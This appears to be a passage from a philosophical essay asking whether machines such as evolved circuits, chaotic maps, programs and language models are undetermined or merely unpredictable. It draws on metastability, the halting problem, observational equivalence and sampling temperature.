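Thermal noise, the random motion of electrons in any warm conductor, is present in every chip, and so are quantum effects. They therefore don't distinguish an evolved circuit from a designed one, though a circuit that relies on stray capacitances and half-formed oscillations may seem to leave more to chance. Designers limit the effect of small disturbances by driving each gate firmly to 0 or 1. A well-known exception is metastability, in which a circuit element temporarily settles at neither value, and engineers have a formula for how often this causes failures.

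The place is a flip-flop, the circuit that stores one bit at each tick of a clock. If its input changes just as the clock ticks, the flip-flop can be left near the midpoint between 0 and 1. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares this metastable condition to a ball resting on top of a hump, which the slightest breath of wind will send down one side or the other. Inside the flip-flop, two amplifiers drive each other, so the voltage difference V between them grows exponentially:

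V(t) = V₀ · exp(t/τ)

Here V₀ is the initial difference and τ is a time constant that depends on the flip-flop's capacitance and gain. The flip-flop has settled once V reaches some fixed value V₁, which takes τ · ln(V₁/V₀). The closer it starts to perfect balance, the longer it takes to settle, with no upper limit.

Ginosar turns this into a failure rate. Let the clock tick f₁ times a second, let the input change f₂ times a second at moments unrelated to the clock, and let T be the width of the dangerous window around each tick. The flip-flop then becomes metastable T · f₁ · f₂ times a second. The probability that it is still metastable after a further time t is exp(−t/τ). If the rest of the chip reads the output after waiting t, the mean time between failures is

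MTBF = exp(t/τ) / (T · f₁ · f₂)

If τ and T are both 50 picoseconds, the clock runs at 100 MHz and the input changes 10 million times a second, the flip-flop becomes metastable 50,000 times a second.

| Settling time t | exp(t/τ) | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 4.85 × 10⁸ | 9,700 seconds, or about 2.7 hours |
| 2 nanoseconds | 2.35 × 10¹⁷ | 4.7 × 10¹² seconds, or about 150,000 years |

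One extra nanosecond turns a useless chip into one that will probably run for thousands of years without failing, but the failure rate never reaches zero. According to 2017 lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, every practical logic circuit with inputs of this kind will eventually fail through metastability. The University of Washington's *Calculating probability of failure* notes that the rates add up, so a chip with a thousand such flip-flops would fail about every 150 years.

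The formula's constants are physical properties of the silicon and can vary widely. In one of Ginosar's examples, a healthy modern chip has a τ of 10 picoseconds and would fail once in 4 × 10²⁹ years. In another, low voltage and high temperature raise τ to 100 picoseconds, and the mean time between failures falls to a minute or two, even though the input changes far less often.

He also describes a spacecraft, which he calls J, that passed a year of continuous tests without a glitch before its power supply burned out. None of its designers could work out why, even though people had designed every part of it. An outside engineer eventually found that two synchronisers, circuits meant to guard against metastability, had read the same signal and settled on different values, which switched on too many units at once.

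Metastability does not show that a chip is undetermined. The equation for V gives only one course for each starting value. Ginosar explains that probability comes in because nobody knows exactly when the input changed relative to the clock, or how much noise there was at that moment. He advises taking lightly the common claim that a flip-flop sticks in the middle until a random process frees it.

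With τ at 50 picoseconds, exponential growth turns a difference of a millionth of a volt into a tenth of a volt in less than 0.6 nanoseconds. If noise contains an element of pure chance, as the usual reading of quantum mechanics implies, an ordinary designed flip-flop can amplify that element into a 0 or a 1. Thompson's evolved circuit may well be more exposed to noise, since it amplifies small differences in its loops after every pulse, but it has no source of chance that a designed chip lacks.

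### The same bits on different silicon

A better argument for calling the evolved circuit less determined starts from the design rules that evolution dropped. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, point out that designers must prevent anything their simplified model leaves out from affecting the finished circuit. When they manage this, the configuration and the input determine what the chip does, so every working copy of the chip behaves the same way given the same configuration and input. Evolution on the real chip needed no model, so nothing prevented physical effects that a designer's model would leave out from affecting the circuit's behaviour.

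Thompson and Layzell's 1999 analysis includes evidence that the 1996 report lacked. When they loaded the circuit's configuration into a different chip of the same model, it performed worse. Other groups have found the same kind of dependence on physical conditions. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reports that its evolved oscillators changed frequency with temperature and from one piece of silicon to another.

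It helps to write the behaviour of a chip as a function of three things:

behaviour = F(c, p, u)

Here c is the configuration, u is the input over time, and p is every other physical factor that matters, including delays, stray capacitances, temperature, supply voltage and noise. For a chip that follows the design rules, p makes no difference as long as it stays within data sheet limits, so a simpler function G(c, u) gives the same results. No such function exists for Thompson's circuit. The objection is therefore correct in the sense that the evolved circuit is less determined by its configuration than a designed one.

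Together, c, p and u may still determine the outcome. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands had already produced a case in which every variable was known. They simulated 100 logic gates, gave each a random delay between 1 and 5 nanoseconds, and kept those delays fixed while a genetic algorithm evolved the gates' functions and wiring. The target was a slow oscillation at 1 kHz. After 40 generations the best circuit ran at about 4 kHz, some 4,500 times slower than the best of the random starting population. It used beating, in which trains of spikes at slightly different frequencies combine to give a much lower one. With new random delays and the same wiring, the circuit did no better than a random one.

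Nothing in this simulated oscillator is hidden or left to chance. The wiring and the delays together determine every spike, and running the program again with the same values would give the same spikes. Someone who had only the wiring diagram, and tried it with two sets of delays, might think the circuit was unpredictable, because the wiring alone does not determine the spikes.

For a real chip, p is much harder to specify. Bird and Layzell, whom Dharna and colleagues quote, concluded from a later experiment that unconstrained hardware evolution may exploit any physical characteristic that can influence a circuit, including those of its surroundings. No laboratory can restore all of these exactly, so Thompson's measurements can't establish that his circuit was fully determined by its physical state, and such measurements couldn't establish it for a designed chip either. Thompson's measurements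 do show that the circuit's behaviour changed with changes in temperature or silicon, as one would expect if its physical state determined its behaviour.

The contrast with designed chips is also less sharp than G(c, u) suggests. Outside their rated temperatures, digital chips tend to fail abruptly, whereas the evolved circuit's behaviour shifted gradually. But even within those limits, the configuration and the logic values of the inputs do not always fully determine what a designed chip does. Ginosar explains that when a synchroniser passes on a signal that is out of step with the clock, its output changes either one or two clock ticks later, depending on analogue details. Designers accept this uncertainty and build the rest of the chip to tolerate either delay.

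### One cause, two effects

Dropping the design rules made Thompson's circuit hard to read and also made it depend on its particular piece of silicon. Other circuits have only one of these properties, so their occurring together here doesn't show that one caused the other.

The hand-made ring of cells that Whitley and colleagues tested was fully understood, yet its frequency differed from chip to chip. Their evolved oscillator was also unsteady on the chip it evolved on, where its frequency could miss the target by as much as 100 Hz either way. Among the possible causes they listed was that the one-second test may have been too short to select for a steady rhythm. If so, a longer test might have removed the unsteadiness without making the circuit any easier to understand.

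*CircuitsDNA* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) evolves multipliers that trade some accuracy for smaller size. Mutations can add, delete and rewire gates freely, but the search allows only seven standard kinds of gate and no feedback loops. Before a smaller candidate can replace the current best, a program has to prove that its error stays within a set limit for every possible input. If the proof takes too long, a second program checks every input, which for two 8-bit numbers means 65,536 pairs. One resulting design took up 27% less area than an exact multiplier. Nobody has to know why a particular gate is there, and where gates share logic it may be very hard to say, but the list of gates and connections still fixes the answer on any chip that meets the design's timing and voltage requirements.

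Opacity and dependence on the silicon can also be changed separately in a circuit like Thompson's. The 1999 analysis made his circuit less opaque but did not change its dependence on the silicon. In his 1996 report, Thompson had proposed reducing that dependence by testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on how well it coped with all of them. He later built a rig along these lines, called the Evolvatron. A configuration that passed such a test would depend much less on any one piece of silicon, but the score would not favour circuits that people could read.

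## Can a fully determined machine be impossible to predict?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had planned but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her claim was weaker than the one later readers drew from it, that a machine can never surprise the person who gives it orders. In the same notes she imagined making up formulas and running the engine on them to get numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought to look for, although she expected this to have little practical use.

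In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered the claim that machines cannot surprise anyone by citing his own experience: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He would calculate in a hurry, assume that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, and forget the assumption before he ran the experiment. He suggested that people who make the claim suppose that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact.

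Turing admitted that machines surprised him partly because he was careless, and a more careful person would have been surprised less often. But even a forecaster who took every care and knew the complete rule could not predict some determined machines.

### Chaos

A simple rule repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225 and so on. The rule is fully known and leaves nothing to chance. The philosopher Charlotte Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, treats it as a paradigm of chaos. The table follows two starting values that differ by 1 in the tenth decimal place.

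| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.3000000001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3000 | 0.0000000001 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0434 | 0.00000005 |
| 20 | 0.9418 | 0.9417 | 0.00005 |
| 30 | 0.9502 | 0.9884 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 0.6136 | 0.1748 | 0.44 |

The substitution x = sin²θ shows why this happens. It turns 4x(1 − x) into 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ, along with any error in it. The error in x itself grows by a factor of |4 − 8x|, which ranges from 0 to 4, but on average it also doubles. After n steps, an initial error e is roughly e · 2ⁿ. Growing from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.1, a factor of 10⁹, takes 9/log₁₀2, or about 30 steps. Each further correct decimal digit in the starting value extends the forecast by 1/log₁₀2, or about 3.3 steps. Forecasting the hundredth step to within 0.1 would require about 31 correct digits, and nobody can measure any physical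 quantity that precisely.

The forecaster lacks data, and better mathematics would not make up for it. The same change of variable gives a formula for the state after n steps, sin²(2ⁿθ), where θ is the starting angle, so the forecaster can calculate step 100 without calculating the 99 before it. But the formula still multiplies any error in θ by 2¹⁰⁰.

Werndl disagrees with the many writers who think this fast growth of errors is what chaos added to our understanding of prediction. Errors double at every step under the rule "replace x with 2x", which nobody calls chaotic. Chaotic systems can also have regions where errors shrink for a while. In the map above, 0.50 and 0.51 differ by 0.01, but their successors, 1 and 0.9996, differ by only 0.0004.

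She proposes to define chaos by a property called mixing, which she compares to a drop of ink spreading through a glass of water. Let A and B be two ranges of states, and let P(B) be the probability of finding the system in B, which one can read as the share of time it spends there in the long run. The system is mixing if, for every such A and B,

P(B now | A n steps ago) − P(B) → 0 as n grows.

Knowing where the system was long enough ago makes almost no difference to the probability of where it is now. In the example, x spends half its time below 0.5 in the long run. Suppose someone knows that the starting value lay between 0.3 and 0.3000000001. At step 10 they still know x to about seven decimal places. By step 40 the possible values have spread over the whole range dozens of times, and the probability that x is below 0.5 is within one percentage point of a half, which is almost what it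 would be if they knew nothing about the starting value.

Werndl's qualifier "sufficiently past" matters because recent measurements still help with prediction. A forecaster who measures x again to ten digits can predict about 30 more steps. Long-run averages are also predictable for almost every starting value. For instance, about 20% of all values will be above 0.9, though nobody can say which ones.

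Turing thought that digital computers escape this kind of trouble. In the universe at large, he wrote, displacing a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Digital computers are discrete-state machines, which jump between clearly separate states, and a slightly wrong voltage still counts as the same 0 or 1. He granted that strictly speaking there are no such machines, since everything moves continuously. Treating a computer as one fails, for example, when a flip-flop is caught between its two values. But he was right about working digital chips. When a computer runs the map with 16-digit numbers, its results no longer match the exact values after about 50 steps, because each step adds a small rounding error. But it makes the same errors on every run, so anyone with the same program and arithmetic can reproduce its output digit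 for digit.

### Questions that no general method can answer

Someone who knows a digital machine's program and starting state has all the data there is, but may still find it hard to work out what the machine will do. Consider a program that takes a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, the program takes 111 steps, and the number climbs as high as 9,232. Computers have checked every starting number up to more than 10²⁰, and the program always stopped, but after decades of trying, mathematicians have not proved that it always will.

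In the 1930s Turing proved that any program written to answer questions of this kind will, for some programs, answer wrongly or never answer. His 1950 article gives the example "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" The standard version today is the halting problem, which has a short proof.

Suppose somebody had written a program H that, given the text of any program p and any input i, always reports correctly whether p would eventually stop on i. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program p and does the following:

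1. Run H to find out whether p would stop if given its own text as input.
2. If H reports that p would stop, loop forever.
3. If H reports that p would run forever, stop.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H reports that it will stop, and it stops if H reports that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such H can exist.

In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost any question about what programs do. Take any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. One example is outputting "fire" for at least one input. Suppose a program R could always tell whether a given program has the property. Assume also that a program that runs forever on every input, and never outputs anything, lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same proof works with the opposite property.)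 Choose a program g that has the property. To find out whether a program p stops on input i, write a new program q that first runs p on i, discards the result, and then does whatever g does. If p stops, q behaves exactly like g and has the property. If p never stops, q runs forever on every input and lacks the property. R could therefore solve the halting problem by examining q, which is impossible.

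These theorems rule out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, though people sometimes cite them as if no interesting program could be analyzed. If each loop in a program repeats a fixed number of times, one can tell from the text that the program will stop. Automatic checkers can settle many harder cases and report "don't know" for the rest. An engineer who needs a guarantee can reject any program that the checker cannot handle. This excludes some harmless programs too, but for most purposes the guarantee is worth it.

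Both theorems also assume unlimited memory, but every real machine has a finite number of states, N. If such a machine runs for N steps without stopping, and without new input, it must have been in some state twice. Since each state has exactly one successor, it will repeat the same cycle forever. Running the machine for N steps therefore always shows whether it will ever stop. But N is enormous. Turing estimated that the Manchester computer had about 2¹⁶⁵'⁰⁰⁰ states, or roughly 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰. A computer taking a billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have taken fewer than 10²⁷. Cleverer methods work for many finite machines, but most computer scientists doubt that any fast method works for all of them.

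### Finding out by running it

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that even very simple machines can be "computationally irreducible", meaning that nobody can find their state after n steps with much less work than running all n steps.

Wolfram's best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of cells, each black or white. If a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes its left neighbour's colour at the next step. Otherwise it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. Starting from a single black cell, the middle cell's values are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 (where 1 is black), and they continue with no obvious pattern. Wolfram conjectured that there is no shortcut to the millionth value. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth value takes at least about n steps of work, so the claim was still unproved then, even for Rule 30.

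A complicated appearance is weak evidence of irreducibility. In Rule 90, a close relative, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces an intricate pattern of nested triangles. This pattern is Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers coloured black, so one can work out any row directly. The chaotic map is also irregular, but one can use its formula to calculate any later value without the intermediate steps.

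No single method can forecast, for every program, whether it will stop within t steps much faster than by running it. If one could, a programmer could write a variant of D that runs the method on itself and still has time to do the opposite of the forecast. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a precise theorem along these lines in 1965. The theorem concerns programs as a class, so it leaves open whether a particular program, such as Rule 30, has a shortcut. Wolfram's claim that irreducibility is common in nature and in simple programs is plausible, but it goes well beyond what anyone has proved.

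Irreducibility also doesn't rule out prediction, because someone can run a faster copy of the machine. A copy that runs ten times as fast reaches step one million while the original is still at step one hundred thousand. Predicting an irreducible machine takes a lot of computation, though, and may be impossible to do in time on a slower computer.

### Forecasts that the machine can see

Running a faster copy of a machine fails to predict its behavior if the machine receives the forecast and acts on it. The philosopher Jenann Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light that a beginner could build. If someone feeds it the forecast that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if the forecast is red, it flashes green.

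P is the forecast and A is what the box does, with 0 for red and 1 for green. The box is wired so that A = 1 − P, and the forecast is correct only if P = A. A correct forecast would therefore require P = 1 − P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. The equation is the same even if the forecaster knows everything about the box and has unlimited computing power.

Michael Scriven introduced the puzzle in 1965 in a paper on human behaviour. In his version, the device has the same information as the forecaster, works out the forecast without being told it, and then acts against it. Ismael points out that this led to a debate about whether the forecaster or the device could calculate faster. Her version avoids the issue by requiring the forecaster to give the device the forecast.

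Philosophers who work on this puzzle distinguish an external predictor, who has no effect on the system, from an embedded predictor, who is part of it. Suppose an embedded predictor finds no consistent answer and prints 0 by a fixed default. The box then flashes green, which is coded as 1. An external predictor who knows about the default can forecast this, because the external forecast never reaches the box. The embedded predictor can work it out too, but printing 1 would make that forecast false, even though the box's behavior is determined throughout.

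The trick also depends on the box having only two responses. Suppose a dial marked from 0 to 1 is wired to move to 1 − P when the forecast is P. A forecast of 0.5 then comes true. More generally, if the response stays on the dial and varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will be correct. Ismael observes that published election forecasts influence who turns out to vote. This makes forecasting harder, but a pollster who allowed for the effect could still, in principle, publish a forecast that came true.

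Ismael gives two reasons why Laplace's imagined intelligence, which knows the complete state of the world, fails to predict the box. First, nothing inside the world could have that knowledge. However many facts an embedded predictor collects, they determine the future only together with the fact that nothing else exists that could interfere. Under relativity, some of what will influence a future event, like the starlight in Hoefer's example, cannot have reached the predictor yet. Second, the forecast is itself one of the causes of what the box does, so no calculation can get from the past to the box's behaviour without including the forecast. People can ignore a forecast's effect when they predict the tides, but often not when they predict one another.

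I think the second part is the one that matters for a box on a table. The box's wiring can be robust enough that no distant influence would change which light comes on, and anyone who knows which forecast somebody else has given it can predict what it will do.

Other philosophers reply that nothing here needs explaining. A correct forecast logically cannot reach a working device that falsifies every forecast it receives, much as the program H cannot be written. The comparison holds because D treats H's report exactly as the box treats a forecast, and nobody looks to physics to explain why H does not exist. Ismael's account is still useful for the separate question of when forecasts interfere in practice with what they forecast.

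Scriven took the puzzle to show an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. The physicist Donald MacKay argued from a similar puzzle that a person's choice is in a sense open until the person makes it, even if the brain is a deterministic machine. But unpredictability alone can't establish freedom, since the box with two lights can contradict a prediction as well as any human being can, and nobody thinks it has free will. Predictability doesn't rule out freedom either, since an honest cashier who returns a dropped wallet acts just as freely if a friend correctly predicted it.

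### Stronger players

A weak chess player facing a world champion can't predict the champion's next move but can be almost certain of losing. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that the future would be very hard for us to foresee once minds more intelligent than ours arrived. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later named the chess player's situation "Vingean uncertainty". The reasoning is that a player who could always predict the champion's moves could play those moves and would be just as strong.

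Yudkowsky also stressed what the weaker player can still predict. In a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict a single turn, yet he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. In chess one can put a number on this. The standard rating formula gives the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, as

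1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference between the two ratings. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The ratings come from past results alone, so someone who doesn't even know the rules of chess could make the forecast.

A machine's skill helps us forecast an outcome only if we know which goal the skill serves. A spectator who didn't know whether a chess program was designed to win or to lose as quickly as possible could not use its strength to forecast the result. Knowing the outcome may not be enough either, because how the machine reaches it can also matter, just as a passenger who is sure of reaching the airport may still care whether the driver goes through red lights.

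Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the chess player's problem into an impossibility argument in *Unpredictability of AI* (2020). Suppose a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, a system more intelligent than any human. That person could then make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition. So nobody can predict all of its specific actions, even if they know its final goals. He accepts that its overall results may be easier to predict.

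The conclusion is probably true of unaided people working in real time, but the argument does not establish it more generally. A clerk who carries out a chess program's instructions with pencil and paper will, given enough time, arrive at the program's moves without being any good at chess. Someone with a second copy of the program and a faster computer can find each move before the original program plays it. A person can therefore predict a decision without having the skill to make it. One could reply that the clerk and the program together count as one skilled player, but then the argument no longer shows that people with such tools cannot predict the system.

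Even if nobody can predict all of a system's actions, people may still be able to predict most of them, or the few they care about. A beginner can predict a champion's move when only one move is legal. If a machine's only output is a light that is either on or off, people can be sure it won't print a letter, whatever it computes inside. Yampolskiy's argument is still useful as a warning that someone who checks a more capable system by imagining what they would do in its place will miss the options that only the system can find.

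Superior skill therefore makes a machine hard to predict mainly because the predictor has too little computing power or time to work out the consequences of a known rule. Anyone can read the source code of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Its developers know how it chooses a move but would still lose to it badly.

None of these difficulties depends on opacity. To predict the chaotic map, a forecaster needs more digits, and to predict Rule 30 or Stockfish, a faster computer. To predict the contrary box, the forecaster has to hide the prediction from it. A better explanation of the mechanism would not help with any of these, so even a complete reading of a mechanism is not enough to predict what it will do. Turing noticed the reverse in machines that learn, where the teacher will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside but may still be able to predict the pupil's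 behaviour to some extent.

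## How can one tell an undetermined machine from one that is only unread?

The most direct way to find out is a replay test, in which someone returns the machine to an earlier state, supplies the same inputs and checks whether it behaves the same way. The tester doesn't have to understand the machine, so the test works for an evolved circuit as well as a designed one.

Two runs of a determined machine must match if they start from the same complete state and receive the same inputs. If two runs differ, the conditions the tester restored do not determine the behaviour. Either chance caused the difference or an unrecorded variable had changed, and the mismatch alone does not show which.

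### What matching runs are worth

Suppose a machine departs from its usual behaviour by chance, with probability p in each run. The probability of seeing no departure in n runs is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.003 and n = 1,000, the chance that every run matches is about 5%. A thousand matching runs are therefore good evidence that departures are rarer than about three in a thousand. But a machine that departs once in a million runs would pass the same test 99.9% of the time.

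The result of a replay test also depends on the level of description. The unclocked networks of Norman-Tenazas and colleagues would fail if the tester compared their fast internal signals, but they might pass if the tester compared only their answers.

An unrecorded variable that stays constant throughout a test goes unnoticed. Someone might keep Thompson's evolved circuit in an unheated room with no thermometer, and every morning load the same 1,800 bits and play the same 1 kHz tone. On most mornings the output would stay at 0 volts, but on a few it would jump briefly to +5 volts, as it did when Thompson cooled the chip. If they tested only in summer, they would conclude that the configuration and the tone determine the output, but after a full year of tests they might conclude that the circuit has a random element. Both conclusions would be wrong, and with a thermometer they would see that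 the jumps come on cold mornings.

Temperature might not explain every jump. If the jumps came at different moments on two equally cold mornings, the tester would have to look for another variable, such as ripple in the power supply. Failing to find a variable that accounts for the differences would not prove that the jumps happen by chance, because there may always be another one the tester hasn't checked. But a long and careful search that finds nothing is still some evidence of chance.

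The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2007 study by Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery as showing that a tossed coin lands the same way every time if the starting conditions are controlled precisely enough. That result doesn't settle whether nature as a whole is deterministic. Physicists who believe in quantum chance also expect large objects to behave repeatably, because the quantum effects average out.

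### Coin tosses from a rule without chance

Someone who can watch a machine but not reset it has much less evidence. A simple example is the doubling map, which takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part. For instance, 0.3 becomes 0.6, and 0.6 doubles to 1.2, which becomes 0.2. Suppose an observer sees only a lamp, which is off (0) when x is below one half and on (1) otherwise.

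| Step | x | x in binary | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6875 | 0.1011 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.011 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |

The lamp readings 1, 0, 1, 1 are the binary digits of the starting value. Doubling a number in binary moves every digit one place to the left, just as multiplying by ten does in decimal. The first digit after the point becomes the whole part, which the rule then drops. That digit is 1 if x is at least one half and 0 otherwise, so the lamp shows each digit just before the rule drops it.

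The number in the table has only four binary digits, and after them the lamp stays off. With probability 1, a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has endless binary digits with no repeating pattern. The starting values that begin with a given string of n digits fill an interval of length 1/2ⁿ. For example, those that begin with 101 lie between 0.625 and 0.75, an interval of length 1/8. Every string of n readings therefore has probability 1/2ⁿ, the same as in n tosses of a fair coin. However many readings the observer has seen, the next one is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

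All the randomness comes from the choice of the starting value. The rule adds none, but the lamp keeps revealing digits the observer has not seen.

A more precise instrument doesn't remove the appearance of chance. Suppose it shows the first ten binary digits of x, which gives 1,024 possible readings. At each step the first digit drops out, the other nine move up, and a new tenth digit appears, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each reading can lead to exactly two next readings. This is also true of an instrument that shows a hundred digits, because it doesn't show the hundred-and-first.

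Replays also don't show whether a machine is undetermined or only unread, unless the tester can restore x exactly. If the tester can set only the first thirty digits of x, two runs will give the same first thirty lamp readings, but after that the readings will match no more often than two separate series of coin tosses.

### When the records fit both descriptions

Charlotte Werndl's *Evidence for the Deterministic or the Indeterministic Description?* gives a physical version of this example using the baker's transformation, a rule that moves a point (x, y) around a square. The rule stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and stacks the right half on top of the left. The x-coordinate follows the doubling map. The rule also describes an idealised particle bouncing off a set of mirrors.

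An observer who records only whether the particle is in the upper or lower half of the square gets fair coin tosses. If the observer instead records which of sixteen cells the particle is in, the results are no longer independent, because each cell can lead to only two others, with probability one half each. The record is still exactly what a chance process with those sixteen outcomes would produce. Werndl lists eleven successive positions that could have come from the particle or from the chance process.

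She calls a deterministic description and a chance description observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every sequence of readings. For a large class of deterministic systems, no instrument with finitely many possible readings can remove the appearance of chance. However many steps ahead the observer looks, at least one current reading leaves the later reading uncertain. The class includes two hard balls colliding in a box, and a billiard ball on a frictionless table with rounded obstacles.

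Conversely, for any chance process, one can construct a deterministic system that produces the same record. Its state is an entire history of the process, past and future, and its rule moves along that history one step at a time. Werndl (2011), in *On the observational equivalence of continuous-time deterministic and indeterministic descriptions*, calls this construction "a cheat", because the state already contains the future it is meant to explain.

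A stronger result doesn't rely on this trick. In *Statistical properties of chaotic systems*, the mathematicians Ornstein and Weiss (1991) compared physical systems such as the billiard table with semi-Markov processes, a widely used kind of chance process. Such a process has finitely many outcomes. It stays at each outcome for a set time, then moves to another with a probability that depends only on the current one. Ornstein and Weiss proved that for any ε greater than zero, however small, the ball's possible paths can be paired with the histories of some semi-Markov process so that the two stay within a distance ε of each other, except for a fraction of the time smaller than ε.

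The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov thought that a quantity now called Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which measures how much new information observations can keep producing, would separate deterministic systems from undetermined ones. The doubling map is deterministic and produces one bit per step, but Kolmogorov expected the deterministic systems that scientists use in practice to produce none in the long run. From the 1960s onwards, mathematicians found that many of those systems do keep producing new information.

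The philosopher Patrick Suppes concluded that determinists could keep their view "knowing they cannot be empirically refuted", and that their opponents could too. Ornstein and Weiss suggested that there may be no philosophical distinction between processes governed by roulette wheels and processes governed by Newton's laws. Werndl answers that the distinction holds even if the two kinds of process produce matching records. She is surely right, because the results that establish such matches compare two different kinds of system and so presuppose the distinction.

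### Choosing by finer measurement or by theory

John Winnie disputed Suppes's conclusion. He argued that if finer and finer measurements keep revealing smaller-scale structure, this is good inductive evidence that the underlying system is deterministic, even though each measurement taken alone is consistent with a chance process.

Two imaginary boxes show where this argument works and where it fails. Box A holds a number with endless binary digits and applies the doubling map, which drops the first digit and moves the others up at each step. Box B holds only ten digits and does the same, but fills the empty last place by a genuinely random toss. An instrument that shows five, six, seven or eight digits gives the same statistics for both boxes, and each extra digit reveals finer structure in both. Following Winnie's argument, an observer with these instruments would conclude that both boxes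 are deterministic, which is wrong about box B. An instrument that could show eleven digits would separate them, because box B has no eleventh digit.

Werndl makes the same criticism in general terms. Winnie's argument works if there is no limit to how finely one can measure, but fails if one has to choose between the two descriptions using existing instruments. She suggests looking for indirect evidence from theory instead. She compares this to the way animal breeders' results support Darwin's theory of natural selection, because one general theory covers both natural and artificial selection. Similarly, every successful test of Newtonian mechanics on other objects supports the deterministic description of the bouncing particle. A chance process invented only to match the particle's record has no such support. In another case, the theory that involves chance might be better supported.

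For Thompson's circuit, well-tested physics is more useful than a longer record of the output. It explains why transistors slow down or speed up with temperature, so a cold room is a much better explanation of the stray jumps than a special kind of randomness in evolved circuits. It also predicts thermal noise in every chip, so it doesn't support the claim that the circuit's voltages repeat exactly.

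Theory doesn't always decide the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, David Bohm's deterministic version of quantum mechanics gives the same predictions as the standard version with chance, given a suitable assumption about where the particles start. Measurements in the area that both versions cover therefore couldn't show which is correct. The entry also reports David Wallace's argument that Bohm's approach does not yet offer an alternative to the quantum field theories behind modern particle physics. This counts against it in the way Werndl describes.

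### Ignorance, or chance at its own level?

Philosophers disagree about what the lamp's probability of one half means if the rule behind it is deterministic. On the orthodox view, held by Popper and David Lewis among others, the probability only measures what the observer doesn't know. Anyone who learned x could bet on the lamp and win every time.

List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, argue that a deterministic world can also contain objective chance. They describe a system by its possible histories. A history is deterministic if, at every moment, what has happened so far has only one possible continuation. Every history of the doubling machine is deterministic if it records x. But if a history records only the lamp, the sequence off, on, off can continue either way, because some of the starting values that produce it lead to off next and others to on. Histories that never branch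 at one level of description can therefore branch at a higher one.

List and Pivato also claim that one can separate chance from ignorance at every level. Suppose an instrument shows the first two digits of x, so the possible readings are 00, 01, 10 and 11. An observer who missed the current reading should give each a probability of one quarter for the next step. An observer who saw 01 should give 10 and 11 a probability of one half each. The first observer's extra uncertainty is ignorance, and reading the record would remove it. The second observer's uncertainty remains even with the complete record, and List and Pivato would call it chance at that level.

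The dispute then depends on what information counts as the past. List and Pivato accept the common requirement that someone who knows the chance of an event should be exactly that confident it will happen, whatever else they know about the past. The lamp's chance of one half meets this requirement only if "the past" means past readings. If it includes past values of x, someone who knows them should be certain of the next reading.

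*The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* gives a reason to stay at the higher level: if our best explanations of something need a property, and the rest of science is compatible with it, we have good reason to treat the property as real. This argument is stronger for markets or the weather, which nobody can explain particle by particle, than for a lamp whose rule fits on one line. In both cases, the two sides would place the same bets and expect the same results from a replay test, and neither claims that the same value of x could be followed by two different values.

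### Why a language model gives different answers

Much of a language model's state is easier to restore than a voltage or a value of x, because the weights, the prompt and the program are finite strings of bits that a computer can copy exactly. Yet a chatbot will usually give two different answers if someone asks it the same question twice.

Most of this variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the network computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

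pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is a setting called the temperature, which is unrelated to heat. A low T gives almost all the probability to the highest-scoring token, and a high T spreads it more evenly. To choose a token, the software takes a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random generator. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a number below 0.5 selects the first, one from 0.5 to 0.8 the second, and anything higher the third. The generator's seed is an unrecorded variable to a user who cannot see it, and using the same seed again should reproduce the answer.

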